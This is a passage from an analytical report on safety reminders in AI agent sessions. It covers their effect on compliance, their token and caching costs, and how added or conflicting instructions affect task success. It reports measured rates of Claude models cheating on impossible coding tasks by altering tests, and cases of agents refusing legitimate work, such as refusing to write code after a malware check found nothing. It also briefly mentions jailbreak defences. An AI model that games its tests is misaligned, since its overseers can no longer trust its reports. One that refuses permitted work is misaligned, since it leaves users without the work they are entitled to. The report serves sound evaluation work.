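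A poor memory agent can make the working agent worse. On a separate set of command-line tasks, using an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent lowered the average score from 0.709 to 0.693, and training it raised the score to 0.734. Even Opus 4.6 sometimes stated guesses too confidently or raised needless concerns that led to extra checks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also trains a model to decide when to intervene. A quick process that uses little compute decides, a slower one works out the guidance, and a developer can control how often the model intervenes.

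### Reminders on a schedule

Repeating an instruction on a fixed schedule is simpler because it needs no second model. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?*, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of customer service conversations from τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The models under test played the customer, not the agent, so drift meant losing track of what the customer wanted.

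At each turn, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with GPT-4.1's in the same conversation. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. With the reminders, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in three models. The lower divergence shows only that the models became more like GPT-4.1, but a separate model also rated their replies as a better fit for the customer's profile and goal. On its scale of 1 to 5, LLaMA 3.1 70B's score rose from 2.69 to 3.42.

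Without reminders, divergence varied around a stable level. Dongre and colleagues model the average change in divergence from one turn to the next as a + b·D, where D is the current divergence and b is negative. D therefore tends toward −a/b. If reminders reduce divergence by an average of δ per turn, this level falls by δ/|b|. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent.

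If drift from a safety rule also levels off, a developer wouldn't need to repeat the rule more often as a session gets longer. However, these conversations were far shorter than a day-long agent session. The equation also can't show whether reminders lose their effect, because it assumes that each unit of δ lowers the level by the same amount.

In a separate writing task, a reminder restored compliance with a single rule. LLaMA 3.1 8B had to rewrite a passage in 100 to 130 words while the user kept asking for a looser style. It wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160. After a reminder at turn 4, it wrote 125. The rule was in the conversation throughout, so the reminder worked by making it recent. In some of the customer service conversations, though, drift resumed after the reminders.

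Scheduled reminders may matter most for prohibitions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents read a policy file with eight formatting rules at the second turn of a debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25, while still including a required incident number every time. Besides attention dilution, Gamage leaves open the possibility that each reply containing the incident number reinforces that rule by adding an example to the context. Obeying the ban on bullet points adds no such example, so repeating the ban could provide the missing reinforcement.

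The evidence that prohibitions are generally weak is mixed. In the same test, Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell to 53%, but it followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule at any depth, so a reminder could barely have improved its compliance.

Gamage advises repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, and states that this restores compliance. No run in the study included a repeated rule, so the claim is a prediction. The intervals are also too long for a safety rule, because Gamage based them on the turn at which compliance falls below 50%. A developer who followed the advice would let the model break the rule in almost half of its replies before repeating it. Gamage found that failures tracked the number of tokens in the context rather than the number of turns, so it would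 make more sense to measure the interval in tokens.

### Repeating text within one prompt

Experiments on single prompts come closest to isolating the effect of repetition, because an instruction in a short prompt is never far from the model's response. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the whole prompt twice. A language model processes text from left to right, so it reads the first words of a prompt without information from later ones. When it reads the second copy, it can use the entire first copy to interpret every word. When Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models answered without reasoning first, repetition improved their results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none.

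When models used reasoning, repeating the whole prompt had a neutral to slightly positive effect. Agents often use reasoning, so they would gain less. Repeating the whole prompt also preserves the balance between the rule and the task. A safety reminder repeats only the rule, so we can't assume it is equally harmless.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) tested the effect of repeating a single instruction. The models had to decide whether the writer of a social media post was depressed and answer only yes or no. Repeating the request for a yes or no at the end of the prompt improved several Mistral-based models by more than 10% and most others by 1% to 2%, but it made Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. These models are long out of date and the instruction concerned only the format of the answer, but the result is an early sign that the same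 repetition can help one model and hurt another.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to safety with Self-Reminder, a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses the method as a baseline and reproduces its wording. A sentence before the user's question tells the model to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content, and another sentence after the question repeats the instruction. Comparing this with an undefended model measures the combined effect of including a reminder, placing it near the end of the prompt, and repeating it. To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher would also have to test the final sentence on its own.

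### What one instruction achieves

An instruction given once can have a large effect, and a study that compares a reminder with no instruction at all may credit repetition with a benefit that comes from presence. Anthropic's tests of cheating illustrate how large that benefit can be. The company gives models coding tasks that have no honest solution and measures how often they cheat, for example by altering the tests that check their work. It then repeats the experiment with a prompt that tells the model to do exactly what the task describes, to ask if anything is unclear, and to report failures without working around them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report that Anthropic published with that model in April 2026, gives these cheating rates:

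| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The three Opus models cheated equally often without the prompt, but the prompt lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points in one and 32.5 in another. An instruction's effect evidently depends on the model as well as the wording, so a developer can't assume that a reminder tuned for one model will suit its successor.

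The prompt can also fail. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, includes a similar test in which models operate a computer's graphical interface. In that test, the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Repeating an instruction is unlikely to help if a model responds badly to it the first time.

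*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) made a similar comparison over a wider range of risks. It tested agents with a "Warning" prompt that contained explicit safety reminders and with a "Trust" prompt. For most models and most types of risk, agents took fewer unsafe actions under the Warning prompt, but the improvement was small for risks classed as robustness. The comparison tests the presence of a warning. It had no neutral prompt as a baseline, so some of the difference may come from agents being less careful under the Trust prompt.

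### Whether gains shrink with each repeat

None of these experiments compared one, five and twenty copies of a fixed safety rule in the same agent, so the evidence on how the gains change with repetition is indirect. If the copies come before the same action, the gains almost certainly shrink, because the first copy leaves so little to improve. When the user restated the rule once in the tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5's violation rate fell by 11.4 percentage points to 1.0%, so a second copy could lower it by at most one more point.

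Attention dilution alone would predict a much slower decline in the benefit of each added copy. In the earlier example of a 50-token instruction among 100,000 other tokens, the second copy adds 0.97 percentage points to the instruction's share of attention, and the tenth still adds 0.84. A developer who looked only at attention would keep adding copies long after compliance had stopped improving.

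When reminders are spread through a session, a later one could improve compliance as much as the first. If an agent works for another hour before reaching a new risky action, the rule's influence may have weakened again. The benefit of another reminder would depend on how much text has been added since the last one and on whether the rule applies to the agent's next action. The number of earlier reminders would matter less, unless the model had learned to ignore them.

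Some designers strictly limit reminders to keep them from turning into noise. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives at most two reminders about unfinished to-do items and at most three of certain other prompts to continue, and it sends some messages only once per run. These are task reminders. A similar cap on safety reminders would be risky, because the harness could use them all in the first hour and have none left for a dangerous action in the third.

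The evidence for a reminder is strongest when the rule is far back in the context, the next action falls under it, and the model often breaks it without one. The reminder should name the rule or the missing step. In the short session that fixed auth.ts, the rule against copying passwords was only a few steps old, so a reminder would probably have changed nothing. The same reminder could prevent a leak if it came after two hours of work, just before the agent publishes a configuration file.

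## What each reminder costs in tokens, money and time

A reminder adds tokens to every request that contains it, even when its rule doesn't apply. A developer can calculate the direct cost from the reminder's length, the number of requests and the provider's prices. Indirect costs, such as the tokens the model uses to reason about the reminder, are harder to calculate and may well be larger.

### Counting the tokens

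Suppose a harness adds a reminder of r tokens to each of N requests. If the reminders are temporary, each request contains one copy, so the model processes rN tokens of reminders over the session and none remain afterwards. If they are persistent, the first request contains one copy, the second contains two, and the last contains N. The copies then occupy rN tokens at the end, and the model has processed

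r(1 + 2 + … + N) = rN(N + 1)/2 tokens.

A reminder of about 50 words is roughly 70 tokens. Over 80 requests, the model processes 5,600 tokens of temporary reminders or 226,800 tokens of persistent ones. The 80 persistent copies take up 5,600 tokens of context, more than Claude Code's system prompt, which Anthropic's *Explore the context window* puts at 4,200. Doubling the number of requests doubles the total for temporary reminders and roughly quadruples it for persistent ones.

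### How caching changes the price

Prompt caching makes most of those 226,800 tokens cheap. As a model processes each token, it calculates intermediate results that it uses again when processing later text. OpenAI explains that the provider saves these results and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. The results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so if the harness changes one word of the system prompt, the provider has to recalculate everything from that word on. If the harness adds text at the end instead, the provider only has to process the new text.

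Providers usually charge 1.25 times the normal input price to save new text and a small fraction of that price to read it again. Call these multipliers w and c. The provider saves each persistent copy once and reads it on every later request, so N copies cost as much as

r[wN + cN(N − 1)/2]

ordinary input tokens. With w = 1.25 and c = 0.1, the 80 copies cost as much as about 29,100 ordinary tokens. Temporary copies come after the saved text and cost the normal price, so 80 of them cost 5,600. Stating the rule once in the system prompt costs only about 640 over the same session.

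Many models still have a c of 0.1, but reading saved text is cheaper on some newer ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that this price fell 75% with the release of Claude Fable 5.1. The cut lowers the cost of the 80 persistent copies to about 12,500 ordinary tokens but does not change the cost of temporary ones.

The table applies the formula to prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's caching guide. For Fable 5.2, w is assumed to be 1.25, as it is for Anthropic's other models.

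| Model | Input price per million tokens | c | 80 persistent copies | 80 temporary copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | 0.1 | 29.1 cents | 5.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 0.05 | 14.4 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 0.025 | 10.0 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 0.05 | 7.2 cents | 2.2 cents |

How often a reminder is added can matter as much as whether it is persistent or temporary. With c = 0.1, adding a persistent reminder to every fifth request costs the same as 5,600 ordinary tokens over 80 requests, and so does adding a temporary reminder to every request. On Opus 5.5, the persistent reminders cost the same as 3,500 ordinary tokens.

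These sums are small compared with the cost of the rest of a session. In a hypothetical but plausible example, a session starts with 10,000 tokens and each of 80 requests adds 2,000, including 500 that the model wrote. On Opus 5.5, the input costs $2.27 and the output $0.80. Persistent reminders on every request add about 2% to the total, and temporary ones add less than 1%.

### Mistakes that break the cache

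A badly placed reminder can cost far more than the price of its own tokens. If the harness in this example rewrote the system prompt before every request to refresh the safety rule, the provider would save nearly the whole context again each time, and the input would cost about $36 instead of $2.27.

A temporary reminder at the end can cause the same problem. With Anthropic's interface, the developer marks where the saved text should end. If the mark comes after a temporary reminder, the saved text ends with words that are missing from the next request, so the provider finds no match and saves everything again. Anthropic illustrates this mistake with a timestamp that changes on every request, and warns that its automatic setting puts the mark on the last block that can be cached. Pydantic avoids the problem by placing the mark just before the reminder.

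The fault can also be in a gateway, a program that passes an agent's requests to a provider. *fix(bedrock): inline mid-conversation system messages to preserve prompt cache*, by the programmer mickgvirtu, describes a gateway to Amazon's Bedrock service that moved every system message to the front of the request, including reminders that Claude Code had placed later in the session. Each new reminder therefore changed the start of the context. LiteLLM's *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident* reports a caching failure in another gateway that also involved system messages in the middle of a conversation. Claude models have accepted such messages only since May 2026.

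According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, some gateways remove the caching marks without reporting an error. The user then pays the normal price for the whole history on every request, which brings the input cost of the example session to about $29.

From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface places the text in its "instructions" field after the rest of the input, and OpenAI charges full price for that text on every request. A 70-token safety rule in that field therefore works and costs the same as a temporary reminder added to every request. But a developer who also keeps 5,000 tokens of standing instructions there pays full price for those too. If OpenAI read them from the cache, they would cost as much as 250 ordinary tokens per request. OpenAI recommends putting reusable instructions in a message at the start of the input.

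### Checking users' estimates

A Claude Code user estimated that the malware reminder took up 400 tokens per file read and 20,000 to 40,000 per session, which implies 50 to 100 reads. But the text users quoted is only about 50 words, or about 70 tokens. Piebald counted 87 tokens in the April 2026 version and notes that counts in a real session may differ by about 20. At 87 tokens each, 50 to 100 copies take up 4,350 to 8,700 tokens, about a fifth of the user's estimate.

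Several things could explain the gap. The user may have counted characters, since 87 tokens are roughly 350 characters. The estimate may also have included other reminders from around the same time, such as Claude Code's 97-token note that a file has changed. Or it may have included the model's reasoning. Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, so 60 tokens of reasoning about each reminder would cost as much as 300 input tokens and bring the total close to 400.

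Repeated processing could also explain the estimate. If each read takes one request and c is 0.1, the formula gives a cost of 16,100 to 53,900 ordinary tokens for 50 to 100 persistent copies, which is close to the user's range. The estimate may therefore be a reasonable measure of cost, but it is several times too high as a count of the inserted text.

Larger claims need the same check because the same reminders can produce very different figures. A hundred persistent copies of the 87-token reminder occupy 8,700 tokens of context. Over the session, the model processes about 440,000 tokens of reminder text, which costs 13 cents on Opus 5.5. A user who reports "hundreds of thousands of tokens" may be right about the amount processed but have spent very little on it.

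*Transparency & Trust*, another of y-agent's analyses of Claude Code, estimates that reminders of all kinds, not just safety reminders, add 2,000 to 5,000 tokens to the history of a typical 20-turn session in planning mode. Anthropic documents that Claude Code normally marks its mid-session notices for caching, although the article states that reminders "cannot be cached". Once a persistent reminder is in the cached history, the provider bills it at the lower rate for cached tokens.

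### Reasoning, extra calls and delay

A model may reason about a reminder before it continues, for example to confirm that a file isn't malware. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that this is expensive because a model can process a long input in one pass but has to run once for every token it writes.

Suppose the model writes 60 tokens of reasoning about the reminder on each of 80 requests. At five times the input price, these 4,800 tokens cost as much as 24,000 input tokens. Recent Claude models also keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, where it counts as input on later requests. On Opus 5.5, that adds the equivalent of about 15,200 input tokens. The reasoning would cost about 16 cents in total, more than twice as much as the persistent reminders that prompted it. Temporary reminders don't avoid this cost, because the reasoning stays in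 the history after they are removed.

The model would also take longer. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, writing 4,800 tokens takes 48 seconds. Reading a 70-token reminder should take much less time than writing 60 tokens about it. These calculations depend on assumed amounts of reasoning, and the evidence from real sessions consists of users' reports. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, an essay by a Claude user, describes a reminder the user set up that intermittently orders Claude to reread a file of instructions. The user reports that this usually takes the first few seconds after a prompt.

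A reminder that requires a tool call costs much more than one that only states a rule, because the result has to go back to the model in another request. With 100,000 tokens in the context, rereading the saved history once on Opus 5.5 costs as much as 5,000 ordinary tokens, or about 71 temporary reminders of 70 tokens each. This excludes the cost of any file the tool call returns and of the model's output.

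Reminders written by a second model also add calls. Pydantic's LLMReminder makes one extra call for each reminder, and the working agent's next request has to wait for that call to finish. The tool adds the call's usage to the run's total, so a developer can measure it directly. For fixed reminders, Anthropic's API reports how many input tokens it wrote to the cache, read from the cache or processed at the normal price, but not how much of the model's reasoning concerned the reminder.

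### Earlier compaction and repeated costs in subagents

Persistent reminders take up context, so compaction happens sooner. In the example session, a 200,000-token limit allows 95 requests without reminders and about 92 with a 70-token reminder on each. The difference is larger when each request adds little text. If each adds only 300 tokens, compaction comes after about 514 requests with reminders, instead of 633 without them.

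Anthropic says Claude Code writes the compaction summary in a separate request that contains the full history. On Opus 5.5, reading 200,000 tokens of history costs 4 cents if they are still cached and 80 cents if they have expired, plus the price of the summary. By default, Anthropic's API keeps cached text for only five minutes after its last use, so a long test run just before compaction can cause the higher charge. Compaction also removes the accumulated copies of the reminder, which stops their cost from growing indefinitely.

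Each subagent that receives reminders adds its own cost. If the subagents only divide up existing work, the total may still fall, because fewer copies of the reminder accumulate in each context. On Opus 5.5, 80 requests in one session with persistent reminders cost the equivalent of 18,060 ordinary tokens, while four subagents with 20 requests each cost 9,660. But subagents often have to reread files that the main agent has already read, and each read can trigger another reminder.

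The cost becomes noticeable when a job uses many subagents. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. If 1,000 subagents each made 80 requests with a 70-token reminder, persistent copies would cost about $100 and temporary ones about $45. These estimates exclude any tokens the subagents spend reasoning about the reminders.

A reminder costs even more when it makes an agent abandon its task. One user of Anthropic's hosted agents reported paying for sessions in which the agent checked files for malware, found none, and still refused to write any code. In the example session on Opus 5.5, input and output together cost $3.07. Abandoning a session like that near its end would waste as much money as persistent reminders add to about 40 successful sessions.

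## How extra and conflicting instructions lower task success

A reminder's tokens cost little, but the reminder does more harm if it makes the agent fail. Extra text can cause failure in three ways. Instruction load means the model has more rules than it can satisfy at once. Irrelevant context distracts the model from the task. An instruction conflict means the model can't obey one instruction without breaking another or leaving the task unfinished.

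All three can occur in the session that fixes auth.ts. Suppose the developer also requires short lines, a comment on every function, a licence notice and descriptive variable names. The model may fix the tests but forget the licence notice because of the load. A malware reminder attached to a harmless login file is irrelevant context, and it could lead the model to review the file's security when the user only wanted the tests to pass. A conflict arises if a test fails because it contains an outdated password. The obvious fix is to copy the current password from auth.ts, but the rule against copying passwords out of the code forbids it.

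Research on these mechanisms concerns instructions in general, such as style rules, project notes and advice drawn from earlier tasks. None of the studies below tests a fixed safety reminder repeated throughout a long agent session.

### Instruction load

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asked 20 models to write a business report including up to 500 specified words. Each word counted as one instruction. When given 500 words, even the best models included only 68% of them.

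Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words when the test was repeated in May 2026. Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, then lengthened the lists. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750. When the lists grew too long, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a note that the report was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or nothing.

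*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) added rules that are harder to satisfy than including a word, such as an exact number of paragraphs and a required closing sentence, and counted only the essays that met every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 met all the rules in 94% of essays when there were 10 rules, in 24% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. The other four models also scored zero or close to it with 80 rules.

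Scoring explains part of the difference from Arize's results. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability p^n. A model that follows each of 40 rules 96.5% of the time would score 96.5% on IFScale but meet all 40 in only 24% of essays, the same share as Sonnet 5.

Failures to follow different rules seem to be nearly independent. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* found this for 14 models writing text. But p, the chance of following each rule, also falls as the number of rules grows. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) predicted how often six models would follow ten rules at once. When they multiplied success rates measured with one rule at a time, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they used rates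 measured with the other nine rules present, the error fell to 2 points.

The same researchers tested short programming problems with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when there were five others. The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable as the number of rules grew. The models date from 2024 and the problems were small, but the result suggests that extra rules reduce compliance more than they reduce task success.

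Repeating a safety reminder adds little load of this kind, because it doesn't give the model another rule to follow. The greater risk is that the model neglects the safety reminder when the harness includes dozens of different ones. If the developer has to cut some, reminders about style and housekeeping are better candidates than the one about safety.

### Irrelevant context

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. This made the models of that time far less accurate, though instructing them to ignore irrelevant information helped.

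Meaningless text affects recent models much less than older ones, at least on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) preceded exam questions with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, the length of 143 copies of a 70-token reminder. On four sets of questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

Accuracy on individual questions changed more than these averages suggest. The researchers measured the change in how often the model answered each question correctly. They define instability as the average size of these changes, ignoring direction, so that gains and losses don't cancel out. If accuracy rises 20 points on one question and falls 20 points on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. After the researchers corrected for chance variation, GPT-5.5's instability reached 4.9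 points on one set. On the tenth of questions with the largest declines, its accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points, and Mistral Large 3's fell by up to 53.2.

The affected questions differed between models, so a developer can't predict them from the task alone. Instability tended to grow with the length of the added text, and more reasoning reduced it somewhat. The main tests used little or no reasoning, so agents that reason at length may be more stable. But an agent takes many steps, and one changed decision can lead to an irreversible action even if the average score stays the same.

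Meaningful text is more distracting than meaningless text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave models material that could plausibly turn up in an agent's context. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across 11 tests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with an unrelated document, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The drop from 77.8 to 48.0 is 38%, but it would be 29% with an ordinary mean, because the researchers used a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight.

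Agents were especially vulnerable to distractors. On customer service tasks for a shop, unrelated chat alone lowered Gemini's score from 74.8 to 40.0. Tools improved results on problems without distractors, but when distractors were present, the model did worse with tools than without them. Prompting was no longer a reliable fix either. In one small model, it changed the average score by between −6% and +2%, depending on the distractor.

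A safety reminder is more meaningful than random words but much shorter than a stray chat or document. It probably distracts current models only a little on average, but it could distract them more when it resembles the task, as a malware warning does in a session about security software.

Long contexts can also cause models to withhold answers when there are no reminders. In another of Eliav's experiments, models read facts about a fictional universe and then judged statements that contained false figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered when the context held about 2,000 tokens but declined in 90% of cases at 128,000. Sonnet 5 declined in 15% of cases at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. If an agent becomes evasive late in a session, the developer should compare it with an equally long session without reminders before concluding that the reminders are the cause.

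### Instruction conflict

Instructions from several sources can conflict even when each is sensible, a problem that Breunig calls "context clash". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives an example from the company's use of Claude Code. Some requests told the model both to "leave documentation as appropriate" and not to add comments, because the system prompt, the user and other instruction files disagreed. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but doing so took more careful reasoning. A conflict can therefore use extra tokens even when the task succeeds.

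Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested which instruction models follow when instructions conflict. They gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five different naming styles for the same field, and varied only how they delivered them. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, the models that chose between them followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases. When the instructions were in separate messages, the rate was only 23% to 63%, depending on the model.

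Model families differed widely in which instructions they followed. When user messages, tool results or saved notes conflicted, Qwen 3 models followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time. When a later instruction conflicted with an operator's rule at the start of the context, every Qwen model usually followed the later instruction, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator's rule when they took an action. The researchers' keyword search found that no more than 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a developer is unlikely to discover a conflict by reading the output.

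If other models behave similarly, a reminder's exact position affects whether the agent follows it. The agent could put the user's request ahead of a reminder appended below it in the same message, but follow the same reminder if it arrived in a separate, later message. That helps when the reminder is right, but it can cause problems when circumstances change. Suppose a reminder forbids sharing internal documents without approval, and the user then obtains approval and passes it on. If the harness keeps inserting a flat ban, each new copy is more recent than the approval, and the agent may refuse a legitimate request. The harness should update the reminder or stop inserting it once the user has met its condition.

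### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

An instruction can also conflict with how a model works best. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes such a case. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Shortly before the model's release, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal tests and released the instruction with the new model on April 16.

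Users had already been complaining about Claude Code since early March. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to the length limit and two earlier changes. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

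During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the length limit on April 20, four days after releasing it.

The 3% comes from a single evaluation, and Anthropic says the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much a typical instruction lowers performance. Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit hurt the model, but it may have left too little room to work out the next step between tool calls. Like many safety reminders, the line applied at every step, though it appeared only once in the context.

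Anthropic then announced tighter controls on changes to Claude Code's system prompt. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change, continue to test lines by removing them, and use instructions written for one model only with that model. Any change that might make the model less capable would also have a trial period and a gradual rollout. A developer who copies these controls should apply them to reminders too, because removing only lines of the system prompt leaves the reminders in place.

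### Removing and adding instructions in coding agents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt included instructions to write no comments by default and never to write multi-line comment blocks. The new one has an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. For example, the instructions for reviewing code are now in a separate file that the model loads when it needs them.

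Anthropic also removed repeated instructions from its system prompt. Earlier models sometimes needed an instruction more than once, or followed it more readily when it appeared near the end of the context, so the system prompt repeated instructions from the tool descriptions. Anthropic reports that it found it could delete these duplicates with newer models, but this finding concerns instructions for using tools, not safety reminders.

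The result is weaker evidence about safety rules. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the model followed them before and after the cut. It says some of the old constraints were meant to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. Those outcomes are rare, so a coding evaluation could easily miss an increase. The company's evaluations also showed no loss from the length limit at first.

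Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents with and without context files, which contain a project's standing instructions for agents. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

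The agents followed the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files. Files written by a model raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with those files. The extra instructions made the agents do more work without clearly changing how often they succeeded.

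*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved its tasks in 55.6% of runs when the system prompt always included the context file and in 53.3% without it. For Codex, the figures were 56.9% and 58.8%. The experiment used only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri's inspection of near misses suggests that the files made so little difference because they supplied facts about the project, while the agents failed by designing or writing the code badly.

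One specific warning did seem to help: in one project, the file included a note that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file in the system prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and it finished about 23% sooner. This comparison covers only five tasks, so the differences may be due to chance.

### Guidelines learned from earlier tasks

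The clearest evidence that many instructions can help comes from IBM. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents write short lessons after practice tasks and merged the duplicates into guidelines. They then tested the agents on 168 new tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of email, payment and similar apps.

| Model | Guidelines supplied | Tasks completed |
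|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, selected for the task | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2% |

DeepSeek's gain of 9.5 percentage points means it completed 16 more tasks. When the researchers ran the same configuration twice, about 32 tasks changed between success and failure, but the totals barely changed. They treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, so the overall gain is convincing, but the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed about seven more tasks with a selection than with its full set. GPT-5.5 gained about five tasks, and GLM-5 gained none.

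A guideline about one app matters only when the agent uses that app, so these 191 guidelines impose a different load from Eliav's 80 rules, which an essay must satisfy all at once. The model has to recognise which guidelines apply, and the results suggest that stronger models do this better. The full set still increased tokens per task by 78%.

A single wrong guideline caused the agent to fail a task. The guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. The guideline was wrong even though many practice runs had produced it. After the researchers rewrote it by hand, the agent completed the task again.

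In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models in three simulated environments, letting the agents update their memories over ten rounds. Agents that stored rules succeeded in 49.0% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records of earlier runs. Storing rules led to worse results in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment. Agents did best, at 59.9%, when they kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

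On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of cases when the system discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored the guidance for later tasks. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the record of those actions enters its memory, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record, even if the original is gone.

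### When added guidance helps or harms

The two memory studies are compatible. IBM's agents learned from practice tasks graded by an independent checker, and their guidelines stayed fixed during the test. Wang and colleagues' agents kept learning from runs that earlier rules had influenced, so errors had more chances to recur. In both studies, a large store of guidance hurt the weaker model more. Added guidance seems to help when it is correct, applies to the task, and covers something the model would otherwise get wrong. It does harm when it is wrong, when it restricts a method the model needs, or when there is so much of it that the model can't pick out what matters.

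A safety reminder restricts the work, so a developer shouldn't expect gains like IBM's. Of the three mechanisms, conflict is the most plausible cause of a large loss. Even the first copy of a reminder can create a conflict, for example when ambiguous wording makes a rule seem to forbid legitimate work. Rewriting the rule might solve that problem, but reducing the number of copies wouldn't.

Subagents often run on a smaller model than the main session. A reminder that the main model handles well could distract or confuse the smaller one, so the developer has to test it on both.

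Wang and colleagues distinguish between storing and discarding guidance across tasks, so this distinction doesn't show that temporary reminders are better than persistent ones within a session. But their account of how errors return suggests a limit to temporary reminders. If a badly worded reminder makes an agent refuse to edit a file, the refusal stays in the history after the reminder is gone.

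## Off-topic remarks, early stopping and misread reminders

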